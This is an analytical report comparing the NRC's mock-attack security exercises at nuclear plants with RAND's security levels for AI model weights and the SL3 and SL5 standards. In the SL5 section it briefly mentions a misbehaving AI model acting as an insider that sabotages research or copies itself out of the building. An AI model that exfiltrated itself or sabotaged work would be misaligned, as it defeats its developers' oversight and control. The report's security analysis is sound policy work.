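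An ineffective exercise also led to a formal finding. The NRC grades the significance of findings at reactors as green (very low), white (low to moderate), yellow (substantial) or red (high). Once the licensee has corrected a green finding, the NRC takes no further action. More significant findings can lead to extra inspections and, if the problems are serious or numerous enough, an order to shut the plant down. If a licensee breaks the rules, the NRC can also fine it or suspend or revoke its licence.

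In practice a lost exercise didn't lead to any of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 resulted in a green finding, which means very low significance. That is an odd rating for an exercise in which the attackers destroyed everything they needed to damage the core. NRC staff point out that time-outs and simulations can skew a result, so a plant that loses an exercise might well have won the real fight. That's true, but the same distortions can also help a plant win an exercise when it might have lost the real fight. If single results are unreliable, the better remedy would be to hold more exercises.

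### The changes of 2026

The commissioners' decision of April 2026 changes how the NRC treats the result, who writes the scenario and, eventually, who runs the attack.

The staff had proposed to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they thought had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset, and to stop treating a lost exercise as a finding in itself. The licensee would still have to correct its weaknesses, and inspectors would still check some of the corrections. The commissioners agreed that outcomes should focus on learning. Licensees may well be more candid about their mistakes if exercises are no longer judged as won or lost. However, the staff noted in their paper that the NRC would have to change its annual report to Congress, because it would no longer formally decide who had won. The public would then lose its simplest evidence of whether the defences work.

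Licensees can also now choose to write the scenarios. The NRC will still pick the target sets, the attackers' approach and the parts of the DBT to test. The licensee will use these to write the detailed attack plan, which the NRC has to approve. Staff expected most plants to choose this option. They took the idea partly from emergency drills, for which licensees already write the scenarios, and partly from the Department of Energy, whose inspectors choose from a catalogue of scenarios that each site's own team writes. The staff acknowledged that the department's method doesn't exactly match the NRC's situation, because it tests security at government facilities.

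The staff planned two further changes that didn't need the commissioners' vote. One would cap the difficulty of a scenario, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. In a hypothetical version, each weapon or tactic might be worth a number of points, and no scenario could exceed 20. The staff want to keep the attack reasonable for a private guard force, but they concede that a cap could create a "perception" that exercises don't test the full DBT. Exercises would in fact fall short of the full DBT if the cap excluded a combination of capabilities that the DBT allows. The other change would end live testing of certain tactics because they are hard to simulate fairly. Inspectors would look for weaknesses against those tactics in other ways.

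These changes will greatly reduce the time inspectors spend on each inspection. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that an inspection with two exercises would take 144 hours if the licensee writes the scenarios and 208 if the NRC does. With one exercise, it would take about 32 hours less, or between 112 and 176 hours, compared with 393 before the changes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the wider set of changes keeps the goals of security inspection while using about half the resources.

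The largest change is due after 2028, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will only observe exercises run by licensees. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for this in July 2025. NRC staff list three features of the programme that limit conflicts of interest, as section 170D requires: an independent attacking team, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. They add that none of these applies when the NRC observes a licensee's exercise. Unless the NRC finds substitutes, it will rely entirely on exercises that lack these protections.

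It is unclear whether this would satisfy the law. Under Section 170D, the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations, which suggests that it must do more than watch them. But it has to mitigate conflicts of interest only as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) describes the decision as phasing out a programme that Congress mandated after September 11, and links the decision to growing interference by the Trump administration. The commissioners have told their staff to produce a plan for the transition by June 2028, and to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's equipment and attacking teams. The NRC is to adjust its oversight promptly if security gets significantly worse in the meantime, but it may take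 longer to notice because there will be fewer mock attacks and no formal results.

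## What the exercises have found and how they have gone wrong

Before September 2001, guards lost at least one mock attack in more than a third of the NRC's evaluations. Since 2004 they have lost far less often. Plants are better defended now, but the NRC has also changed the test several times, so the earlier and later results are hard to compare.

### The exercises of 1991 to 2001

Most of what the public knows about the early exercises comes from GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003). GAO read the reports on all 80 evaluations that the NRC held between 1991 and September 2001, when the NRC suspended the programme. An evaluation could include several mock attacks, and 12 of the 68 sites went through two evaluations. The guards failed to defeat the attackers at least once in 29 of the 80 evaluations.

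The NRC had approved a security plan for each of these plants before letting it operate, but the exercises exposed problems that nobody could have found by reading the plans. In seven evaluations, for example, guards misunderstood or misapplied the NRC's guidance on when they could use deadly force. Owners also had to report serious security problems to the NRC every quarter, but they reported none at any of the 104 reactors between the start of 2001 and the middle of 2003.

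*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) gives a higher failure rate for the early years. Lyman writes that the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998 and that 27 of them (47%) couldn't stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. He is a critic of the NRC who directs nuclear power safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has campaigned on the subject since before September 11. If his count and GAO's used the same definition of a loss, guards lost in only two of the 23 evaluations after 1998, so either plants improved very quickly or the definitions differ.

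The results depended heavily on how much a plant had prepared. The NRC gave up to 12 months' notice, and many owners used the time to add guards, build barriers or provide extra training. GAO found that guards lost in 10 of the 45 evaluations (22%) where the owner had strengthened the defences in one of these ways, and in 19 of the 35 (54%) where the plant relied on the defences in its security plan.

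Owners who prepared hard for the exercise may have run better plants anyway, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of preparation. But the failure rate on a normal day could also have been higher than 54%, because some of the 35 defences counted as ordinary seem to have used extra guards. The evaluation reports mention extra guards in only 11 cases, while an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plan called for, by an average of 80%. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations went ahead without extra guards, so at least seven of the 35 had them.

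Owners could also send the extra guards home after an exercise, because the NRC could hold a plant only to its security plan and the additions weren't in it. In November 2000 the NRC stopped owners from adding guards or barriers for an exercise, but it held only eight evaluations under the new policy before suspending the programme. The Department of Energy, which tests its own sites, instead let a site strengthen its defences for an exercise but then required it to write the improvements into its security plan, and inspectors came back to check.

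Other features of the test favoured the defenders. The attackers had been trained to defend plants, not attack them, and some were managers with little training of either kind. Most participants carried rubber guns, so referees had to decide who had shot whom, and in one exercise the referees reported that they couldn't tell. The NRC was also slow to report the results, taking 98 days on average. It then gave the owner an average of 51 more days to make permanent corrections, but required temporary protection sooner if a weakness was severe.

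The NRC never tested a plant against everything in the DBT. The official who had run the programme told GAO that a full test would have been too rigorous, that the attackers would have won too often, and that the programme might not have survived. The fear was reasonable. According to Lyman, the industry was embarrassed by the results and pressed the NRC to shut the programme down, which it did in the summer of 1998. The NRC restored it only after Captain David Orrik, who led the exercises, and other staff objected and the dispute reached the press. No law or regulation required these exercises, and a regulator in that position has a reason to keep the test easy.

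The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) complained that a draft of GAO's review lacked balance and gave the agency too little credit for its work since September 11. After publication, the NRC (2003) told Representative Edward Markey that GAO had misrepresented "the current high level of security" at the plants. GAO replied that most of the recent work had strengthened the plants and not the NRC's oversight of them, and that the old exercises were the only systematic evidence available while the programme was suspended. The NRC was right that results from the 1990s were weak evidence of how secure plants were in 2003. But its main answer on the exercises was that new ones would be more frequent and more realistic, which more or less concedes GAO's criticism. The programme it launched in late 2004 had a three-year cycle, trained attackers and laser equipment, all of which GAO had recommended.

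### The results since 2004

From the launch of the new programme to the end of 2010, the NRC held 136 inspections, typically with three mock attacks each. Holt and Andrews report that the attackers destroyed a complete target set in ten of those attacks, about 2.5% of the roughly 400 held. The NRC took each of these results to mean that the plant's protection against the DBT was inadequate, and said that the plants promptly added security measures. The inspections also produced 72 findings of security deficiencies, 58 of them of relatively low significance. An earlier edition of Holt and Andrews's report counts eight successful attacks in 112 inspections through 2009, so the attackers succeeded twice in the next 24 inspections and the rate hardly changed.

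The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that it planned 36 exercises for 2025 but cancelled two because of bad weather and one because of that autumn's lapse in government funding. Of the 33 it held, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Guards lost eight exercises between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two losses in any year and none in 2020 or 2024.

Lyman puts the current failure rate at five to ten percent of plants each year. That is roughly right as a share of the plants tested in a year, but so few are tested that one result can move the rate by several points. In 2023, for example, guards lost one exercise, and Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) gives 18 force-on-force inspections for that year.

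| Period | Number tested | Number in which the guards lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001, defences as in the security plan | 35 evaluations | 19 | 54% |
| 1991–2001, defences strengthened beforehand | 45 evaluations | 10 | 22% |
| 2004–2010 | 136 inspections | At most 10 | At most 7% |
| 2023 | 18 inspections | 1 | 6% |
| 2025 | 18 inspections | At most 2 | At most 11% |

(The "at most" figures allow for the possibility that guards lost twice in the same inspection.)

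The improvement after 2004 is probably real. The new DBT had more attackers with better weapons, and the attackers were properly trained, yet the guards lost less often. Even Lyman, who thinks the NRC is now dismantling the system, accepts that security has improved significantly since the 1990s. The size of the improvement is less certain because the counting changed. GAO counted an evaluation as lost if the guards failed to defeat the attackers even once, whereas the later figures count only attacks that destroyed a complete target set, so some of the early losses might be rated marginal today.

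Only one of the 18 inspections in 2025 was at a fuel facility, and it led to no violations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees just two such facilities, so there is very little evidence about theft.

Figures from the NRC's other security inspections also depend on how thoroughly inspectors check. In 2025 the NRC carried out 162 security inspections of all kinds, 10% fewer than the year before, but they produced 48% fewer findings. The NRC attributes the drop in findings partly to better results in several areas and partly to a change in its approach. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples its procedures required, unless a plant was performing badly.

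Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, and force-on-force inspections produced five. Inspectors also completed 22 reviews of target sets and 53 reviews of changes to security plans with no findings, in a year when mock attackers won two exercises. The reviews and the lost exercises may have been at different plants, so this is only weak evidence that reviews miss what mock attackers find. Inspectors who examined plants' protective strategies, however, found six problems.

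### One company on both sides

The NRC required the industry to supply a trained attacking force, drawn from the security officers of many plants, for every exercise after October 2004. The industry chose Wackenhut, a security company that later became part of G4S, to manage the force. Wackenhut already guarded many American nuclear plants, so at those plants one company would be responsible for both the attack and the defence. GAO told Congress in September 2004 that the choice raised "questions about the force's independence", according to Holt and Andrews.

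Wackenhut had a commercial reason to want the defenders to win wherever it held the security contract, because a plant owner whose guards lost might hire a different company. This conflict of interest could matter even if nobody rigged an exercise. The NRC barred attackers from taking part in exercises at their home plants, which stopped them from going easy on the guards they worked with. But Wackenhut officers who attacked another Wackenhut plant, and the managers who ran the attacking force, still put their employer's contract at risk if the attackers won.

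The NRC, again judging its own programme, reported that the industry's attacking teams continued to be "credible, well-trained, and consistent" in 2010. There is no public proof that Wackenhut's attackers ever held back. The same conflict of interest would arise if a company that sold security to an AI developer also tested that security.

### Y-12: a compromised test and a real break-in

GAO had a particular reason to worry about Wackenhut, which the Department of Energy had accused of cheating in earlier exercises at Y-12, a government site in Tennessee that the company guarded. Y-12 makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. In January 2004 the department's inspector general reported that guards had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks shortly before a June 2003 exercise, and called the results tainted and unreliable. Current and former guards described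 similar practices going back to the 1980s.

A guard who knows the attackers' route can wait for them there. The plant will then do well in the exercise even if its alarms are poor and its guards are slow. This kind of cheating hides the weaknesses an exercise is meant to find, so the site may be worse off than if it had held no exercise.

Y-12 faced a real intrusion before dawn on 28 July 2012. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outer wall of the building that stores the uranium. They painted slogans on it and hammered at the concrete. The inspector general found that alarms had gone off as the activists crossed the site, but that guards had become used to false alarms and some cameras weren't working. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

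The protesters were unarmed and had no military training, so they were much weaker than the attackers in any DBT. They got as far as they did because the guards were slow to realize that the alarms were real. Force-on-force exercises are a poor test of how quickly guards respond to alarms, because guards who know that a mock attack is due will take every alarm seriously. Inspectors could test this more cheaply by setting off a sensor unannounced and timing how long the guards take to check it.

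The NRC's licensees have had similar lapses. In 2007 a local television station broadcast recordings of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Wackenhut guarded. The plant was already subject to regular force-on-force exercises, but it took a whistleblower to expose the problem. An NRC inspection confirmed that several guards had been inattentive on multiple occasions, and the owner, Exelon, ended its contracts with Wackenhut. As Holt and Andrews describe, the NRC concluded that the lapses had not significantly degraded the plant's security, and in January 2009 it proposed a fine of $65,000. Representative John Dingell accused the NRC of failing to act on credible allegations and to protect the whistleblower.

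### Notice, realism and secrecy

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says its exercises are "as realistic as possible while also ensuring the safety" of employees and the public. The defenders get some notice, because guards at a working nuclear plant carry live ammunition and might shoot mock attackers they weren't expecting. Under the programme that began in 2004, the defenders knew an attack would come within a period of several hours but didn't know what form it would take.

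Safety is a good reason to tell the guards when to expect a mock attack, and the owner needs time to arrange a second shift, but safety doesn't justify letting the owner bring in extra guards for the exercise. The Department of Energy's rule on keeping improvements shows that a regulator can give plenty of notice without rewarding temporary improvements.

Artificial rules can also make the defence look worse than it is. The mock battle tests the plant's own guards, but industry spokespeople point out that a plant's emergency plans also include local, state and federal forces, which would help if an attack threatened to overwhelm the guards. This supports the industry's case only if the guards can hold out until those forces arrive.

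Secrecy is harder to defend in its present form. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the number of exercises that guards lost but puts the details in a separate, non-public document. In January 2009 its staff proposed releasing more about the results of security inspections, but the commissioners split 2–2 and the proposal failed. Opponents argued that the information might help terrorists, while critics of the existing policy said the public needed more detail to be confident in plants' security.

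The risk to security is a good reason not to reveal which door was weak, or at which plant, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. GAO's 2003 review reported how many evaluations were run with strengthened defences, how many the guards lost and that none had tested the full DBT, without identifying any plant that had failed. GAO could do this because it had access to the confidential reports. Without regular reviews of this kind, the public sees how often guards win but not how difficult the mock attacks were to stop.

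### The case for fewer exercises

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) presents the 2026 changes as a way to focus on the issues that matter most to security. NRC staff argue that long periods of concentrated inspection can strain a plant's staffing, training and planning, and that the agency now has more than 25 years of experience to draw on. Fewer mock battles at working reactors would also reduce the risk of an accident.

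These considerations are reasonable, and they would favour smaller exercises if smaller ones revealed as much. The NRC's staff, who had asked for two exercises at each inspection, thought smaller ones would reveal less. One reason was that if there were only one exercise and something went wrong on the day, inspectors would have to come back.

The industry has wanted to run the exercises itself since long before the current efficiency drive. Lyman writes that after the 1998 dispute, plant owners proposed to conduct their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC was on course to accept the proposal anyway when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. In April 2026 the commissioners approved much the same arrangement, which Lyman says their staff hadn't offered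 as an option.

Lyman makes the old system sound more independent than it was. He writes that the NRC provided the mock attackers in the 1990s, but GAO found that the licensees provided them and that some of these attackers could have had an interest in losing. GAO counted this among the programme's weaknesses, so there is already some evidence of what happens when the company under test supplies its own opponents.

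The low failure rate since 2004 is the best evidence that plants could manage with less testing, but it comes from exercises in which the NRC chose the scenarios and trained attackers tried to exploit each plant's weak points. If licensees write easier attacks, guards will lose less often even if they haven't improved, and outsiders won't be able to tell why because the scenarios are secret.

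## Security levels for AI model weights and their attacker classes

RAND's attacker profiles could serve as a first draft of a DBT for AI developers. RAND (2024) sorted the operations that might steal a model's weights into five classes by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, money, time and access behind an operation. The classes range from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the top priorities of the most capable states. RAND also described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the attacker class with the same number.

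### The five attacker classes

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reproduce the full definitions, which come to this:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
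| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure, but no access to the target |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but much less money and skill |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states and similar bodies | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
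| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades |

The classes describe operations, so the same organisation can fall into more than one. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks companies at random and as OC3 when it spends months on one of them. An intelligence agency's ordinary work is OC4, and only its highest priorities are OC5. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A developer that stops at SL4 is therefore assuming that no such state ranks stealing its weights among its highest priorities, and it has no good way of knowing whether that's true.

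The budgets understate states' resources. OC4's $10 million is $100,000 for each of its 100 people, which might not cover their salaries. But a state has already paid for most of its tools and can reuse them, so, as RAND points out, one more operation costs it far less than building the capability from nothing. For the top two classes, the last column of the table probably matters more than the budget.

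OC3 includes both a team of ten outsiders with no access to the company and a lone senior researcher with plenty of access but few other resources. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though it accepts that the measures only partly overlap. A developer could therefore spend enough to reach SL3 and be well protected against one but badly exposed to the other.

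### How RAND chose the measures

To decide what each level should contain, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's systems (four vectors)
- stealing, guessing or misusing credentials (four)
- breaking the system that controls access (four)
- getting round that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the data (three)
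- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers (five)
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as eavesdropping (three)
- physical access to equipment (seven)
- attacks through suppliers (three)
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people (five)

The physical category includes an armed break-in, so the list partly overlaps with the nuclear DBT. RAND generally left out attacks that nobody had carried out in the real world, except when most of the experts who commented thought an attack was new but likely, or when several of them testified to cases that weren't public.

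The experts then helped RAND score how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A measure against a vector goes into the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1. As an invented example, suppose bribing an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 3 for OC3, and 5 for OC4 and OC5. Measures against bribery would then first appear at SL3. RAND judged that eight of the 38 vectors were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so measures against them belong in SL4 or SL5.

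This is a cautious rule, since a score of 2 is enough to bring a measure in. It is also sensitive to small disagreements at the bottom of the scale. If two experts score a vector 1 and a third scores it 2, the average rounds down to 1 and the measure moves to a higher level. But RAND didn't apply the rule mechanically. It called its scores a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. It adjusted the levels through further rounds of consultation and added measures to provide several layers of defence.

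The levels therefore rest on the judgement of the people RAND interviewed. Of the 32 experts, 14 worked for leading AI companies, four had previously worked for such companies, and six came from government. The AI industry's involvement raises a concern similar to GAO's about the nuclear industry's influence on the DBT. It matters less here because RAND's levels are not binding, but a regulator that made them compulsory would be adopting judgements that the regulated companies helped form.

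The experts agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 could do, and much less about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed particularly about side-channel attacks, which extract information from a machine's physical by-products, such as electromagnetic emissions. They also disagreed about which attackers could draw on a large stock of software flaws that nobody else had discovered. The evidence for the top classes is thin because many of the best operations remain secret, and RAND warns that its scores may underestimate these attackers.

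RAND also asked the experts to imagine an attack on an average technology company with only the basic defences of SL1. Their scores helped RAND choose which attacks to defend against, but they don't measure how often an OC3 team would beat a company that had adopted every SL3 measure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues went a little further in their later work by asking experts to rate the defences as well as the attacks, but these ratings are still opinions that nobody checked by carrying out an attack.

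### What a level promises

RAND defines each level by its result. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, an SL3 system can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states. For SL5, RAND says only that someone could "plausibly" claim that the system would thwart most top-priority operations. RAND doesn't attach a number to "likely", just as the NRC doesn't attach one to "high assurance".

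A good defence against one operation may not be enough against many. RAND's scores refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that more attempts raise the overall chance that one will work. If each operation had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be about 40%. Attackers who fail to break into a network can often try again. A nuclear plant faces a similar problem in principle, but a failed assault would be hard to miss and the attackers would be unlikely to get a second chance.

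Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that RAND thinks a system would need to reach that level. At SL1 these include familiar precautions such as encryption and a second proof of identity at login. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds interfaces that let employees use the weights without being able to copy them freely. RAND stresses that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that an organisation might reach the same goal in a different way.

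A company that claims to be "at SL3" might mean that it can stop OC3 attackers, or that it has the measures RAND lists for that level. The second claim is much easier to check, and the standards built on RAND's levels since 2024 concentrate on it.

### A standard for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns one of the benchmarks into a standard with 262 controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can look for. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of controls from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many organisations with demanding security needs already use the catalogue, so a developer wouldn't have to start from scratch.

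The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 report implied a similar number, since it placed eight of its 38 vectors beyond OC3's reach. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months, while the NRC gave plants about 18 months to meet its tougher 2003 DBT. RAND was estimating the timeline for its own standard, though, and a company with old systems and a busy release schedule might well take longer.

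NIST has also drafted guidance on threats to the data centres where companies train and run AI models, and on the gaps in those centres' security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a lawyers' alert from August, describes the draft, which offers basic recommendations and carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

### A first draft for SL5

The standard for the highest level comes from a different group, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together AI developers, data centre companies and government security specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is version 0.1, published in March. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore mainly covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and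 staff vetting. Like RAND's SL3 standard, it builds on NIST's catalogue.

Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker is RAND's OC5, but they ask developers to protect more than RAND did in 2024. Their draft covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It also counts a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider, because the model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the building. This draft contains no measures designed specifically for that threat, though many of the defences against states would help.

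Under the draft, a developer would build and train its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", more isolated areas that each occupy a single site and run only approved code. A physical limit on how fast data could leave an enclave would protect the weights even if the other defences failed.

That bandwidth limit delays a thief, as the stronger inner door at a nuclear plant does. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in a little over two hours. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 93 days. The developer would have much longer to notice, although a thief who went undetected for three months would still get everything.

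Under this limit, developers would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks or other physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They would prefer to allow a network connection if someone could show that it was safe against states, and they list whether it could be among their open questions.

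Other parts of SL5 may be out of reach for now. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them, but the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on that computer's main processor. Nobody has a dependable way to screen outside data for hidden attacks on a model. The draft's five grades of staff vetting are meant to come as close to government clearance as a private company can, but the draft says this may not be enough without government help.

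Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that those they thank don't necessarily endorse it. There is little apparent sign that the developers softened it, since the isolated network it calls for would be inconvenient for their researchers. The draft is more lenient about who checks compliance. Its requirements for buildings come from the American rules for rooms where officials handle highly secret intelligence, but the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would decide whether a building meets them and accredit it.

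### Levels for ideas

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge it used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights," meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A thief with enough computing power can use these insights to build several generations of models, rather than having only the one model that stolen weights provide.

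Their report keeps the five attacker classes and sets out five parallel insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It draws on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, and lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 report, but six are new, including surveillance of the workplace and drawing information out of employees in conversation. An important idea might fit into a few sentences that someone could repeat at a party, so limiting network speed would not stop it from leaking.

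The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 makes these divisions formal and has computer systems enforce them. ISL4 uses cryptography to keep the divisions apart and restricts employees' foreign travel. ISL5 forbids remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site. Experts from intelligence mostly considered the costly physical protections essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

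A developer can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the developer to decide which insights deserve protection and against whom, whereas the NRC makes those decisions for a nuclear plant.

### What developers promise and what outsiders have checked

Developers' current policies use RAND's vocabulary unevenly. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raises the standard to "Security Level 2+" for models that people could seriously misuse. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, who roughly correspond to OC3. Google has therefore promised some additional measures against OC3 attackers but has not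 promised SL3, the level that would be likely to stop them.

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers don't correspond exactly to RAND's. The company has described its original Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model crossed a capability threshold. It brought in the ASL-3 security standard under the version of the policy that took effect in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025).

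Anthropic changed its approach in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, and GovAI counts a RAND security level among these. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the ASL-3 safeguards still apply across Anthropic's models and that its security must now cover insiders as well. He adds that Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include SL4. Anthropic has not, however, committed to reaching that level alone.

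OpenAI, Meta and xAI have made the same general promise to secure model weights that METR found in every policy it compared, but readers can't tell from that promise alone which attackers a developer expects to stop. No leading developer appears to have claimed publicly that it has reached SL4 or SL5.

All of these are statements by the companies about themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the policies from outside in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scoring 12 developers on 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They found that developers often promised to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and kept room for discretion with phrases such as "as appropriate". The scores cover all kinds of risk management, not just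 protecting the weights. They also measure written policies, which may be better or worse than what the companies do.

Evidence about actual defences is much weaker. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's newsletter, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, so they might stop criminals and insiders but not states. This is an informed opinion, not an inspection result. The same newsletter describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced its limited release. Unauthorised use of a model doesn't prove that a thief could have taken its weights. But the weak point seems to have been outside the developer's own staff, and RAND's list of attack vectors includes suppliers with access to information.

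Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks and has rules for selecting external reviewers. A good reviewer might well find gaps in a security argument, but such a review is closer to reading a nuclear plant's security plan than to sending in mock attackers. No outsider appears to have published a live test of whether a leading developer can stop the class of attackers it claims it can stop.

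### How an attacker class differs from a DBT

RAND's classes and the NRC's DBT both describe attackers so that someone can plan a defence. They differ in several ways that affect what a developer would have to do:

| | NRC's design basis threat | RAND's attacker class |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The NRC's commissioners, by vote | RAND's researchers, after consulting experts; the developer chooses which class to defend against |
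| Is it public? | The kinds of attack are; the numbers, weapons and bomb size aren't | Yes, including staff, time and budget |
| Does it assume inside help? | Yes, an insider may take part or pass on information | OC3 includes an insider acting as the attacker; recruiting or planting insiders is among the attack vectors |
| What counts as success? | Stopping the attackers | Stopping the attackers by definition, but having the listed controls in practice |

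AI developers can choose which attackers to prepare for, which is probably the most important difference from nuclear licensees. A licensee can't prepare only for vandals, even if a trained assault team seems unlikely. If a developer chooses SL2 for a model that others think needs SL4, RAND's framework offers no way to settle the disagreement. RAND wanted to explain what each kind of protection requires and leave others to decide how much was necessary.

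Publishing the attacker classes has advantages for AI security. Any engineer can read the five classes without a clearance, and outsiders can argue about whether $1 million is the right figure for OC3. The public can't debate the size of the NRC's attacking team in the same way. RAND can publish its classes partly because they are so broad. Telling a company that it may face ten skilled people for several months doesn't reveal specific weaknesses in its security.

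But the breadth of these classes makes them harder to test against. The DBT specifies weapons and tactics, so the NRC can equip a team to match. A team of "ten experienced professionals" could be excellent at breaking into cloud accounts and poor at recruiting employees, or the other way round, and the two teams would test different defences. The nuclear DBT also combines the insider with the assault team, whereas the definition of OC3 describes insiders and outside attackers separately. RAND's vectors include bribery, but anyone turning OC3 into a specification for a mock attack would still have to decide which skills the team has and whether it begins with an accomplice in the research department.

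### How a developer can have every control and lose its weights

RAND defines the security levels by whether an attacker would fail, while a control list shows whether certain safeguards are in place. Checking the controls is useful because a developer that lacks half of the SL3 controls is unlikely to stop an OC3 team, but a developer that has all of them might still fail to.

A control can work as written and still fail to stop an attacker. Suppose a developer requires two employees to approve any copy of the weights, and an attacker has taken over both of their accounts. The system receives two valid approvals and releases the file. An auditor checking the records later would find that the company had followed the rule. The control was meant to stop one dishonest employee, and it might have worked against that kind of attacker.

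RAND scored its attack vectors separately, but real attackers combine them. A team might bribe a supplier's employee for a password, use it to reach a test system, and find a flaw there that leads to the weights. Each step might look minor on its own. RAND acknowledges that its scores don't capture attackers' ability to combine methods, and that it relied on the experts' general judgement to allow for this when it set the levels.

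The list also covers only attacks that someone has thought of. RAND assumes that capable attackers know methods its experts don't, and cites cases in which states used a new kind of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered it. Engineers at a nuclear plant can also overlook a target set, but their problem is smaller because they study a fixed plant with a limited number of pumps and doors, while a developer's software changes constantly.

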